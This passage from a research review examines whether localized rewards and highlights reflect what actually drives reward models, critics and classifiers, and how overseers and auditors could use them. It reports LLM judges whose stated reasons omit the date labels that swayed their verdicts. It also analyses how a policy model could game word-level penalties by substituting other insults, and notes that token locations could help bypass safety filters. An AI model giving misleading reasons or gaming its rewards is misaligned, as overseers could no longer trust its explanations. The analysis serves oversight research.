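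| HateXplain | MRP, majority marks | 0.141 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| HateXplain | MRP, soft marks | 0.498 | 0.370 | 0.095 |
| HateXplain | SRA, majority marks | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |
| HateXplain | SRA, soft marks | 0.530 | 0.406 | −0.033 |
| HateBRXplain | MRP, majority marks | 0.447 | 0.158 | 0.046 |
| HateBRXplain | MRP, soft marks | 0.465 | 0.299 | 0.115 |
| HateBRXplain | SRA, majority marks | 0.716 | 0.454 | −0.036 |
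| HateBRXplain | SRA, soft marks | 0.429 | 0.388 | 0.040 |

On HateXplain with majority marks, SRA has nearly four times the overlap of MRP but lower comprehensiveness. The cutoff at half exaggerates the difference in overlap. On F1 over single words, SRA scores 0.651 and MRP scores 0.504. The difference in comprehensiveness is small and comes from a single training run, and sufficiency favours SRA. So the table doesn't establish that MRP's highlights are more faithful, but it does show that a very large gain in overlap can come with no clear gain in faithfulness.

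Soft marks raised MRP's overlap on HateXplain from 0.141 to 0.498 but lowered its comprehensiveness from 0.479 to 0.370, so the highlights looked much better while the score depended on them less. This trade-off didn't hold on the Portuguese comments, where soft marks raised both figures for MRP and lowered both for SRA.

In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared attention with other attribution methods. For each method, they trained a classifier that was penalized when the method's word scores differed from people's marks. They then highlighted the words that scored above a threshold, measured their overlap with the marks, and removed them to see how far the classifier's confidence fell. BullySent is a collection of posts that mix Hindi and English.

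| Method | HateXplain, overlap | HateXplain, fall in confidence | BullySent, overlap | BullySent, fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

On HateXplain, attention agreed best with people, but removing the words chosen by integrated gradients lowered the model's confidence most. On BullySent, the two methods had the same overlap with people's choices, but removing their words lowered confidence by very different amounts. A threshold can select more words for one method than for another, so part of the difference may reflect longer highlights. When Qureshi and colleagues highlighted the top-ranked words instead of using a threshold, integrated gradients still produced a larger fall in confidence than attention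 on both collections, by 0.08 and 0.11.

### What training on human marks changes

Human marks can be used to train either the classifier or a separate network that explains it. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a small network, ExpNet, to predict which words people would mark from the attention weights of a frozen BERT classifier. ExpNet learned from marks on film reviews and ungrammatical sentences, yet on HateXplain its highlights had an F1 of 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best of thirteen other methods. SHAP (0.276) and LIME (0.290) did no better than random marking (0.293).

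Adding ExpNet didn't change the classifier, so its scores still depended on the same things as before. ExpNet's highlights might also be more faithful, but Mihaila didn't measure that. He argues that deletion tests are too flawed and that agreement with people is a more principled standard where people have to understand the explanation. Deletion tests do have flaws, but agreement with people can't replace a test of faithfulness. ExpNet closely resembles the imaginary Model A from the start, which scored replies by length while its add-on component highlighted insults. Mihaila also trained ExpNet only on posts that BERT had classified correctly, so its highlights are probably least reliable when BERT is wrong.

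Rehman and colleagues put the marks into the classifier instead, and the results are more encouraging. They trained XLM-R, a small multilingual language model, with and without human marks, and used LIME to highlight words in both cases:

| Language | Overlap F1, without / with marks | Comprehensiveness, without / with | Sufficiency, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 0.514 / 0.549 | 0.647 / 0.740 | 0.309 / 0.138 |
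| Hindi | 0.307 / 0.313 | 0.665 / 0.701 | 0.730 / 0.531 |
| English | 0.389 / 0.467 | 0.650 / 0.745 | 0.124 / 0.056 |

All three measures improved in every language. The attribution method was the same throughout, so the improvement must come from the classifier, which seems to rely more than before on the words LIME highlighted. But the final version of Rehman and colleagues' system adds words chosen by Llama 3.1, a separate language model. Those words can match the ones people marked even if they didn't influence the classifier.

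Qureshi and colleagues conclude that training on marks improved faithfulness in their experiments too. However, they give no explanation scores for the classifier trained without marks, so we can use their figures to compare the four methods but not to show an improvement.

Kamp and colleagues expected sufficiency to predict when such training would help. They reasoned that if the marked words alone support the right label, directing the classifier's attention to them should improve it. They tested this on tasks that included hate speech, film reviews and arguments. Training with marks raised average performance in only 6 to 8 of 14 task versions, depending on the language model, and sufficiency didn't predict which versions improved.

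Some of the models were more accurate on the texts whose marked words did worst by themselves. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency mostly measures the influence of the unmarked words, and suggest renaming it "contextual impact". In one film review, the fragment "the greatest family-oriented" got a higher probability of being positive than the full text, because the rest of the review counted toward a negative label. So a poor sufficiency score doesn't prove that someone marked the wrong words.

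### A quotation written after the verdict

The passage a critic model quotes may also not be the reason for its score. In Text2Grad, the quoted words do determine the token rewards, because a program computes the rewards from the critic's quotations. This isn't guaranteed when a critic outputs the score itself along with a quotation. If the score comes first, the quotation can't have influenced it and may only be a good justification.

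*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari et al., 2026) tested six language models by asking them to pick the better of two texts and then give a reason. A note dated one text to 1950 and the other to 2025, and the dates were later swapped. The swap moved GPT-4o's choices on factual questions by 30 percentage points and Claude 3 Haiku's choices on creative writing by 71, but the reasons they gave for these choices never mentioned the dates. On factual questions, Gemma 3 mentioned the dates in 46 percent of cases and Qwen3 in 57 percent. On creative writing, those figures fell to 0 and 5 percent, although the dates still moved both models' choices by about 30 points.

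A stated reason can be true even if it leaves out another influence. A judge could prefer an answer for both its clarity and its date, and mention only the clarity. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning such a cue. It also shows that acknowledgements of a cue are hard to count: when a language model checked 100 cases, it found only 31 percent of the acknowledgements that people had found. Still, an auditor who read only GPT-4o's reasons would never have discovered that the dates mattered.

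Asking for the evidence first might help. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare summaries. Each judge first wrote notes with quoted passages, then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it couldn't change. The researchers showed each judge false labels saying which kind of system had written each summary, then revealed the true ones. Judges that gave a verdict straight away reversed it 76 to 85 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 22 percent for judges with locked notes.

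Without locked notes, judges that worked through a list of criteria before deciding still reversed 76 to 82 percent of their verdicts. Some of the stability of judges with locked notes may come from ties, because they called 82 to 94 percent of equivalent pairs equal when they saw no labels. Tapwal and colleagues describe resistance to irrelevant labels as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge could ignore every label and still quote a passage that had nothing to do with its score.

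Other checks on critics mostly measure plausibility. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted how many of the human experts' reasons also appeared in a model's list. The best of 19 models gave only about 40 percent of them. In one example, o3 and o3-mini both preferred the same set of advertisements as the experts, who had objected that the other set broke a 100-character limit and left out the product's name. o3 gave both reasons, while o3-mini praised emoji and clear labels.

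Wang and colleagues then trained a judge by rewarding it only when its verdict was right, and rewarding it more when its reasons better matched the experts'. Its verdicts also became more accurate than those of a judge trained on verdicts alone. It wrote its reasons before its verdict, so the reasons could have influenced the verdict, but the researchers didn't test this by changing the reasons.

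Having another language model inspect the explanation is even less reliable. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses one to check whether a judge's explanation logically supports its verdict, but an explanation written to justify the verdict would pass. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) asked language models to rate explanations of why a request had been denied. They gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but their ratings identified faithful explanations barely better than chance (AUC of 0.54 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). One model's answers to a question about the outcome did much better, separating explanations that gave workable advice from the rest with an AUC of 0.97.

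Some evidence favours models' explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether reading a model's explanation of one decision helps to predict its decisions in similar cases. It did for every model tested, and for the best ones it corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But individual explanations could still be badly misleading. In a dilemma about whether a car should swerve, one model's choice contradicted its explanation once the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

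*From Plausible to Actionable* considers word-removal tests unsuitable for explanations that language models write about themselves, and notes that asking for an explanation can change the decision. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) instead estimates which word most affected a model's prediction and trains the model to name it. The training target is therefore based on the model's own behaviour rather than human annotations, but it includes any errors in the estimate.

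None of these studies tested a critic by rewriting the passage it had quoted and asking for a new score. For the rude bread reply, that would mean replacing the insult with a polite clause and giving the result to a fresh copy of the critic, without the first verdict. If the insult was the reason for the low score, the score should rise clearly more than it would from rewriting a harmless sentence of the same length. If a critic quotes "ibuprofen" because the reply to the person on warfarin lacks a warning, the test should add the missing warning, since rewording the quotation would prove nothing.

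## Does knowing the location help to correct a text or a model?

Knowing where a fault lies usually helps to correct it, though often only modestly, and a wrong location can be worse than none. In a 2025 software test, three language models repaired an average of 54.3 out of 230 security flaws when given the exact lines, 46.3 when given no lines and 42.7 when given the wrong ones. Training a policy model can use much less precise locations than editing can, because a single mistake has little effect among thousands of replies.

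### Editing a reply and training a policy model

Even a perfect highlight doesn't show how much of the text a repair has to change. Suppose a program deletes whatever a reward model highlights. If it deletes "stupid" from the bread reply, the user reads "you are clearly too to read a recipe". If it deletes all nine insulting words, the sentence ends "Most people work this out in a week, but". An editor who can rewrite the whole sentence needs only a rough location, while a program that can change only the highlighted words needs exact boundaries, which may differ from those an annotator would mark.

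Training changes the probabilities of words in future replies, not the reply that was scored. Random errors in location partly cancel over many replies, but consistent errors don't. If a reward model always marks "stupid" and never the rest of the insult, it will train the policy model to avoid that word, but the policy model may still insult people in other words.

To help correct either a text or a model, a reward model has to find the faulty passage in new text. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) describes a reward model that learned from marked segments of image descriptions but had to be given the start and end of each segment beforehand. The researchers therefore couldn't use it to choose among new descriptions.

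### Masking words to find what to rewrite

One way to test a location is to rewrite the words there and see whether the verdict changes. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, did this with LLaDA-Guard, a guard model released in September 2026. Guard models check prompts and replies for harmful content, and most simply output "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides parts of a text and measures how well it can restore them, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. Its score is

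s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe),

so a positive score means "unsafe". To rank the tokens, it masks each one in turn and scores the text again:

share of token i = s(full text) − s(text with token i masked).

This is a form of word deletion, and it requires extra scoring for every token. But the objection about broken sentences is weaker here, because LLaDA-Guard was trained on texts with masked words.

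A program then masks the highest-ranked tokens, and LLaDA-Guard fills the gaps on the assumption that the text is safe. Another guard model, Qwen3Guard, classifies the result. If the verdict is still "unsafe", the program masks more tokens, up to a fixed limit. A good ranking should lead to a "safe" verdict after few changes.

Lek and colleagues tried this on users' prompts from three collections and compared masking with attention. The table shows the share of prompts that Qwen3Guard accepted after rewriting:

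| How the tokens were ranked | Smallest budget (%) | Middle budget (%) | Largest budget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard, masking | 37.6 | 53.3 | 60.7 |
| LLaDA-Guard, attention | 21.3 | 46.4 | 53.0 |
| Best result from any other guard model, attention | 19.6 | 43.1 | 52.1 |

Masking helped most at the smallest budget, where the ranking matters most. Its lead at the largest budget may be smaller than the table shows, because the paper's separate figures for the three collections (99, 55 and 17 percent) average 57.0, not 60.7. LLaDA-Guard also filled the gaps for all the rankings, which may have favoured its own ranking.

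In the paper's example, "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" became "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe". The new prompt is harmless, but it is a different request. The same kind of edit to a chatbot's reply could remove an insult but also ruin the advice.

A "safe" verdict doesn't prove that the harm is gone. The judge can accept a harmful rewrite by mistake, and this becomes more likely when a program keeps editing until the judge accepts. If a judge wrongly accepted 5 percent of harmful rewrites, and its mistakes were independent, it would have a 23 percent chance of accepting at least one of five harmful rewrites.

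Judging replies would add another problem, because the prompt can affect the verdict. In a separate test, Lek and colleagues attached the same harmless replies to safe and unsafe prompts. The share of replies that Qwen3Guard labeled unsafe was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts. An editing program that relied on Qwen3Guard could keep changing a harmless reply. The researchers describe their rewriting experiment as a proof of concept.

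### What rewriters left in

Pavlopoulos and colleagues used toxic spans to check rewritten comments, not to guide the rewriting. They tested two systems that turn toxic comments into civil ones. CAE-T5 had learned from large unpaired sets of toxic and civil comments, and SED-T5 from 2,222 toxic comments that people had rewritten. These are the results on ToxicSpans. The first three rows cover only comments with at least one marked span:

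| Measure | CAE-T5 (%) | SED-T5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The system changed every marked span, at least partly | 96.9 | 62.0 |
| A classifier judged the rewrite civil | 92.5 | 63.7 |
| Both | 92.0 | 54.7 |
| Similarity in meaning to the original | 34.5 | 82.1 |

SED-T5 changed every marked span in 62.0 percent of the comments, but the classifier still labeled some of those rewrites toxic (7.3 percent of all comments). In another 9.0 percent, the classifier labeled the rewrite civil although at least one marked span was unchanged. Some of those spans may have been harmless in their new context, but an auditor who checked only the spans or only the classifier's label would miss cases that the other check catches.

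CAE-T5 did better on both checks, but its similarity score was low because it often added content that was not in the original text. A rewrite that changes the subject can easily pass both checks.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues also checked the human rewrites of the 1,354 comments in which their span detector had highlighted something. In all but six, the rewriters had changed every highlighted span. In one of the six, "he's not that stupid" became "he's not stupid", which keeps the highlighted word but is arguably less offensive.

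The detector also flagged 93 of the human rewrites. Some weren't fully civil, such as one that only cut "freaking" from "how freaking narcissistic do you have to be?" Others were false alarms, such as one that called some information "totally useless" instead of "total garbage". The detector therefore mostly pointed to words that people would change anyway. But it had also chosen the spans in the originals, so this check would miss any toxicity that both the detector and the rewriter overlooked.

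### The cost of a wrong location

To measure the value of a location, we need to compare repairs made with and without it. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *PATCHEVAL*, did this for software. They gave language models a function, a self-contained block of code, that contained a known security flaw. A repair counted only if the attack no longer worked and the program still passed its other tests. The table shows how many of the 230 flaws each model repaired:

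| Hint about the faulty lines | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 52 | 44 | 46.3 |
| Exact lines | 50 | 62 | 51 | 54.3 |
| A random line within five lines of the fault | 41 | 51 | 49 | 47.0 |
| A random line further away | 36 | 49 | 43 | 42.7 |

Giving models the exact lines added eight repairs on average, while giving them a distant line reduced repairs by nearly four. A nearby line made almost no difference. By these averages, a system that always gave either the exact lines or a distant one would have to be right about 31 percent of the time for the gains to offset the losses. That figure is rough because the differences amount to a few repairs per model.

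The comparison with values is only suggestive, mainly because software can be tested. When Wei and colleagues told the models why a repair had failed and let them try again for up to five rounds, GPT-4.1 went from 43 repairs to 89 and Gemini from 52 to 122, far more than either gained from being given the exact lines. No such test can show that a condescending remark is gone from a reply, so a wrong hint could lead to a bad edit that nobody notices.

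The models without line hints still had the right function and a description of the flaw. When a software agent had to search the entire codebase, its repairs fell from 53 to 32. A 42-word reply is shorter than many functions, and a model told that the reply contains an insult will hardly need help finding it. Locations should help more in long answers.

Another comparison, using image descriptions, gave a more favourable result. In *TLDR*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, first described in 2024, to mark the wrong words in image descriptions. It learned from correct descriptions and copies in which a language model had planted small errors, such as four ducks instead of one. Three models that can read images then each described 800 pictures, and the reward model flagged 60 of the descriptions in total. The three models tried to correct these with and without the reward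 model's marks. 27 descriptions improved with the marks and 8 improved without them, while 5 got worse in each case.

The reward model wasn't very precise. It classified about 99 percent of tokens correctly in a test with planted errors, but more than 95 percent of the tokens contained no error. Its average precision on the wrong tokens was only 41 to 46 percent, depending on the version. Evidently, rough highlights can still help a model that can compare them with the picture.

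The editing model may not need accurate highlights. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) reports that a language model corrected false summaries better after naming the errors itself than when given spans marked by people, even though its own spans matched the human ones poorly. The researchers conclude that reasoning about the error before editing matters more than getting the span right. This conflicts with the results on software, where pointing to the wrong lines did harm. The reason may be that a wrong location in the instructions misleads a model more easily than its own rough guess does.

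### People working with highlights

Fu and colleagues also asked three annotators to correct machine-written image captions. The annotators took an average of 32.8 seconds per caption with highlights and 110.7 seconds without, but they timed themselves, and the researchers didn't compare the quality of the corrections. Someone who trusts the highlights can save a lot of time by not checking the rest of the caption.

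*QE4PE* (2025), a more careful study by Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, found no such speed-up. The team recruited 42 professional translators, 24 of whom corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch while software logged every keystroke. Some worked without highlights, while others saw highlights based on a trained error detector, the translation system's own uncertainty or earlier translators' edits.

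None of the highlights made the translators consistently faster, not even those based on human edits. Compared with their own later work without highlights, two thirds of the translators were slower on medical abstracts, some taking twice as long, while two thirds were faster on social media posts, by up to three times. Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlights in medical texts led translators to check terminology, which was slow, while errors of style in social media posts were quick to fix.

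Highlights did help with serious errors. The researchers had planted 13 of these, for example by negating a statement, and translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of them. Yet most translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and some called them "more of an eye distraction".

Highlights also changed which passages people edited. Dutch translators who saw highlights based on human edits were 4.3 times as likely to change highlighted text as other text. Those who worked without highlights were 2.6 times as likely to change the same passages as other text. The Dutch translators with highlights also changed less text overall, 10 percent compared with 14 percent, but Italian translators changed more than twice as much text when they had highlights. If people correcting a chatbot's replies behaved like the Dutch group, they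 could fix a highlighted phrase and overlook the missing warning about warfarin, which can't be highlighted because it isn't in the text.

### Sending each reward to its own tokens

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (October 2026) introduces MRTPO, a method for training on several rewards at once. It applies each reward mainly to the tokens that reward concerns, instead of giving every token the same total. The method needs no marked passages and no additional model.

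Each reward in the study comes from a program that checks one thing, such as whether a database query runs. After the policy model writes a reply, MRTPO runs the model over that reply again with the required format, any database error message and the correct query added to the prompt. It then repeats the run with one checker's information left out. If leaving out the error message changes the model's prediction at a token, that token is probably relevant to whether the query runs.

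The size of the change, q, ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with nothing in common. Each token's weight for that reward is

w_t = (1 − β) + β × q_t / (average q in the reply).

The researchers set β to 0.5, so half of the reward is spread evenly across tokens and half is distributed by relevance. For each token, MRTPO multiplies each reward by the token's weight for that reward, then adds the results.

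Suppose the bread reply scores 1.2 below the average reply for civility and 1.0 above it for accuracy. Suppose also that "stupid" is five times as relevant to civility as the average token and a fifth as relevant to accuracy, and that "25" is the reverse. Leaving aside a final rescaling and a cap on extreme values, the two tokens receive:

| Token | Weight for civility | Weight for accuracy | Shared reward | MRTPO |
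|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 3.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −3.0 |
| 25 | 0.6 | 3.0 | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The shared reward slightly discourages both words. MRTPO strongly discourages the insult and encourages the correct temperature.

The measured gains over a shared reward were small but fairly consistent:

| Task | Policy model | Shared reward, average score (%) | MRTPO, average score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
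| Database queries | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| Database queries | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Following instructions | Qwen3-4B | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 57.4 |

On a third task, calling software tools, the final scores were even closer, but models learned faster with MRTPO. After ten training steps, a small model trained with MRTPO used the required format 97 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when trained with the shared reward.

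The researchers also ran the shuffling test missing from the work on toxicity rewards, keeping the weights for each reply but shuffling them among its tokens. The larger model's score on database queries fell from 73.2 to 71.0, slightly below its score with the shared reward, so the gain depended on where the rewards fell.

The locations were still imprecise. In the instruction-following task, each checker reads a known part of the reply, such as a required closing phrase. For instructions that the reply had followed, about 30 percent of the relevance fell on that part, which made up roughly a tenth of the reply. Because half of each reward is spread evenly across the reply, only about a fifth of the total reached that part. This was enough to improve training, but an editor could do little with a highlight that put four fifths of its weight elsewhere.

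When a reply lacked something it should have contained, the relevance moved to where the missing text belonged. For example, when a reply should have opened with a quotation mark, the relevance fell on its first token. This is promising for locating omissions such as the missing warfarin warning.

However, the study didn't test rewards based on another model's judgement, which most rewards for values would be. A developer could compare a model's predictions with and without the instruction "Do not insult the user", but they would probably differ most just after "but you are", where the model can still avoid the insult. By "read a recipe", the instruction would make little difference. The penalty would then discourage the start of the insult without marking all of it, much like the implicit rewards from DPO.

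### Swapping one insult for another

A policy model that loses reward for particular words could learn to express the same contempt in different words. Suppose the reply has reached "you are clearly too", and the policy model has four possible next words. A reward of −3 on a word multiplies its probability by e^−3, or about 0.05, if the price of moving away from the starting model is 1. The probabilities then have to be scaled back up to 100 percent:

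| Next word | Before training (%) | After penalizing "stupid" (%) | After penalizing "stupid" and "dim" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 60 | 6.9 | 12.5 |
| dim | 20 | 46.5 | 4.2 |
| busy | 15 | 34.9 | 62.5 |
| tired | 5 | 11.6 | 20.8 |
| Insults in total | 80 | 53.5 | 16.6 |

Penalizing "stupid" nearly eliminates that word, but more than half of the replies are still insulting because much of its probability shifts to "dim". A detector that checked only for "stupid" would show insults falling from 60 percent to 7 percent.

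A whole-reply reward has the same weakness if the reward model doesn't score "dim" as an insult. But the whole-reply reward also penalizes "you are clearly", which makes this kind of sentence less likely. Highlighting only "stupid" doesn't penalize the rest of the sentence, which encourages the model to substitute another word.

The nearest evidence comes from models that rewrite toxic comments. In the ToxicSpans results, CAE-T5 and SED-T5 sometimes changed every marked span and still produced a toxic comment. Neither had trained against word-level penalties, so this shows only that such substitutions are easy to make. Pavlopoulos and colleagues warn that people could learn which expressions a detector misses and switch to irony or false claims. Lek and colleagues warn that token-level locations could help people get around safety filters. Reinforcement learning could lead a model to the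 same gaps without anyone looking for them, because it favours whatever wording scores higher.

The toxicity results of Wu and colleagues can't settle the question, because they used Perspective both to reward the model and to test it. A better test would be to train two policy models with the same reward model, one on word-level penalties and the other on whole-reply scores. People who didn't know which model wrote each reply would then count the insults, however they were worded. If the first model used far fewer penalized words than the second but insulted users just as often, it would have learned to rephrase its insults.

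Developers can reduce the risk by penalizing the whole insult instead of its rudest word, and by keeping a score for the whole reply alongside the local penalties. They can also have people mark new replies during training and update the reward model so that it penalizes "dim" as much as "stupid".

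## What could overseers and auditors learn from localized rewards?

Overseers could learn where to look in a reply, and auditors could learn what a reward model responds to, but one highlight often can't show both. In controlled studies, good highlights usually made reviewers faster without making them more accurate, and in one experiment they made people much worse at noticing wrong answers. The most informative audits so far have relied more on changing the text and measuring the new score than on highlights.

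### Two jobs for a highlight

An overseer who checks a chatbot's replies needs highlights that match the violations, even if something else produced the score. Because an auditor is checking the reward model itself, the highlights they need are the ones that show what produced the score, even if it was a bad basis for scoring.

An overseer could use the imaginary Model A because it highlights insults, even though it scores replies mostly by length. An auditor would learn more from Model B, which highlights "Try again" because those words lower its scores.

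The same goes for real false alarms. The single charged words that Dhara and Sheth often found behind them don't help in judging the comments, but an auditor can use them to decide what to investigate. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) give each word two scores for this purpose. Necessity measures how far the label depends on the word, and sufficiency measures how far the word produces the label by itself. If "Muslim" is sufficient for the label "hateful", the classifier will flag almost any post about Muslims. If the word is necessary but not sufficient, false alarms will occur only when something else in the post also contributes to the label. Balkır and colleagues found that different values of the two scores for such identity terms were associated with different kinds of false alarm.

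### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

If a reply is only one word long, its score doesn't have to be divided among words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* used such replies to study ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for some models and 256,000 for others.

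The smaller of two models from the same developer gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The larger one scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. The researchers suggest that the smaller model's training put more weight on harmlessness and the larger one's on helpfulness.

Both models gave very low scores to some names for minority groups. The smaller model gave "blacks" −9.25, almost the same as "killers" at −9.31. The larger one gave "homosexuals" −11.31, lower than "jihadists" at −11.06 and just above a piece of code at −11.43.

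The researchers compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices about which of two things they ranked higher. Among more than 7,000 items, visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked the same item 6,591st on average. The agreement between rankings (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.29 between people and models and 0.55 between one model and another. This means a reward model put two random items in the same order as people about 65 percent of the time and in the same order as another reward model about 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

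These low scores needn't mean that the models have learned to rate the groups as bad. The researchers also searched one model for the lowest-scoring answers of two or three tokens, and "Jews" appeared in those answers both when the question was about the greatest thing ever and when it was about the worst. A model that rated the group as bad should have scored the word highly when asked about the worst thing. Low scores on both questions suggest a penalty for naming the group at all, although the answers also contained code fragments, which score badly anyway.

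The researchers think this happens because identity groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected replies used for training. They can't confirm it, because developers document their training data poorly. They also didn't test whether the low scores carry over to a policy model, which might learn to avoid mentioning the groups.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* is therefore more useful to auditors as a list of words to investigate than as evidence about normal replies. "Homosexuals" is a strange answer to the question, and the same word might not lower the score of a paragraph about marriage law. The next step is to swap one group's name for another's in ordinary replies and compare the scores. Neither this test nor the paper's requires access to the model's internals.

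### Quoting an insult and committing one

Suppose a user shows a chatbot the rude bread reply and asks what is wrong with it. A good answer might be: "Telling you that you are 'too stupid to read a recipe' attacks your intelligence and doesn't help you fix your bread." This answer quotes the insult only to explain it. A highlighter trained to find toxic words would probably mark the same words in both replies. An overseer who read only the marked words couldn't tell the insult from the explanation, because the difference is in the surrounding words.

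Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026), in *HARM*, tested how reward models score such explanations. They started with 30,899 social media posts from a collection in which people had written down the stereotypes that posts imply. Four language models explained whether and why each post was offensive, given either the post alone, the post and people's verdict on it, or the post, the verdict, the targeted group and the stereotype.

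The researchers expected the best-informed explanation of an offensive post to be the best. They checked this by having people rank the explanations for 200 of the posts. The table shows how often the better-informed explanation of an offensive post came out ahead:

| Comparison | People (%) | ArmoRM (%) | URM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict against post alone | 48 | 55 | 50 |
| Verdict and stereotype against post alone | 60 | 34 | 25 |
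| Verdict and stereotype against verdict | 59 | 28 | 23 |

People had only a modest preference for the explanations that named the stereotype, so the expected order is a rough standard. But the two reward models, ArmoRM and URM, clearly preferred the ones that didn't.

One post asks why paracetamol tablets are white and answers "Because they work." ArmoRM gave a score of 0.140 to the explanation written from the post alone, which described this as a mild joke about medicine. It gave 0.037 to the best-informed explanation, which described the joke as relying on a stereotype of Black people as lazy. Training a chatbot on these scores would reward it for missing the stereotype.

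Vecchi and colleagues attribute the problem to safety training that penalizes offensive language even when an explanation needs it. As evidence, they rewrote some explanations without the offensive details, and the scores rose by 37 percent on average. The direction of the change matters more than its size, because a small increase in a score near zero is a large percentage. In one example, the score rose almost twentyfold, but only from 0.0015 to 0.0295. The rewrites in their examples were also shorter and vaguer than the originals, so the offensive words weren't the only thing that changed.

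Their own reward model, HARM, uses a new combination of ArmoRM's separate scores for qualities such as coherence. It ranked the best-informed explanation above the one written from the post alone 87 percent of the time, but it had trained on that same order and may partly have learned that harsher explanations are better. In one post, the joke is that a pastor took the phrase "I feel you" too literally. HARM gave 12.5 to an explanation of the joke as harmless wordplay and 28.5 to an explanation of it as a stereotype of pastors as sexual predators. The second reading is possible, but a score that always favours the harsher reading would be a poor guide for an overseer.

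### Tracing a score inside the model

Auditors with access to a reward model's weights can also trace how it computes a score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library for this. The two reward models in the study, ArmoRM and a Skywork model, each have 32 layers with two components per layer. One component, called attention, brings in information from other tokens, and the other, called an MLP, processes the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running total, which at the end of the reply is a list of 4,096 numbers, h. The final scoring layer multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

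r = w · h + b.

The list of weights, w, is a direction in the space of possible totals, and the score depends on how far h extends in that direction. Because h is a sum, the score splits exactly into one term for each component:

r = w · (starting values) + Σ (w · attention output + w · MLP output) + b.

Each term is the credit that a component gets for the score. An exact division of the score can still mislead, though, because later components use what earlier ones produce. Suppose the running total has only two numbers, w is (2, −1), and the starting values and b are zero. An early component detects the insult in the bread reply, and a late one turns that signal into a low score:

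| Component | What it adds | Credit | Change in score if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0.5, 1.0) | 0 | +1.8 |
| Late | (−0.6, 0.6) | −1.8 | +1.8 |

The early component gets no credit because its output has no effect along w. But if we remove it, the late component has no insult to respond to and adds nothing, so the score rises from −1.8 to 0.

Nadaf tested for this problem by altering each component. For one pair of replies at a time, the test replaced a component's output on the preferred reply with its output on the other reply, then measured the change in score. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a component's credit and the size of its effect, which would be 1 if the two rankings matched:

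| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Credit didn't predict how much replacing a component's output would change the score in either model. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs got the most credit, but replacing their outputs hardly changed the score. Replacing the first MLP's output changed it by 30.3 points.

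Although the study covered about 695 pairs per model, this test used only one pair of each type. The 30.3-point change is also suspiciously large, because the scores in Skywork's helpfulness pairs differed by only 6.4 points on average. This suggests that the replacement disrupted the model's processing instead of just carrying over the difference between the replies. The result is good evidence against treating credit as a cause, but weaker evidence that the preference comes from the first MLP. Relying on credit is tempting because computing it takes about ten seconds per pair, while altering all 64 components takes about half an hour.

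Even direct changes can be hard to interpret. Nadaf also found directions inside Skywork that corresponded to concepts, and added them to the running total. Adding "confidence" raised the score, and adding "hedging" raised it nearly as much. An auditor who tested only one of them could easily conclude that Skywork rewards confident replies, or that it rewards cautious ones. All these methods trace components or concepts, so an auditor who wants to know which words mattered still has to rewrite the reply, as in the tests of faithfulness.

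### Faster reviewers, but not more accurate ones

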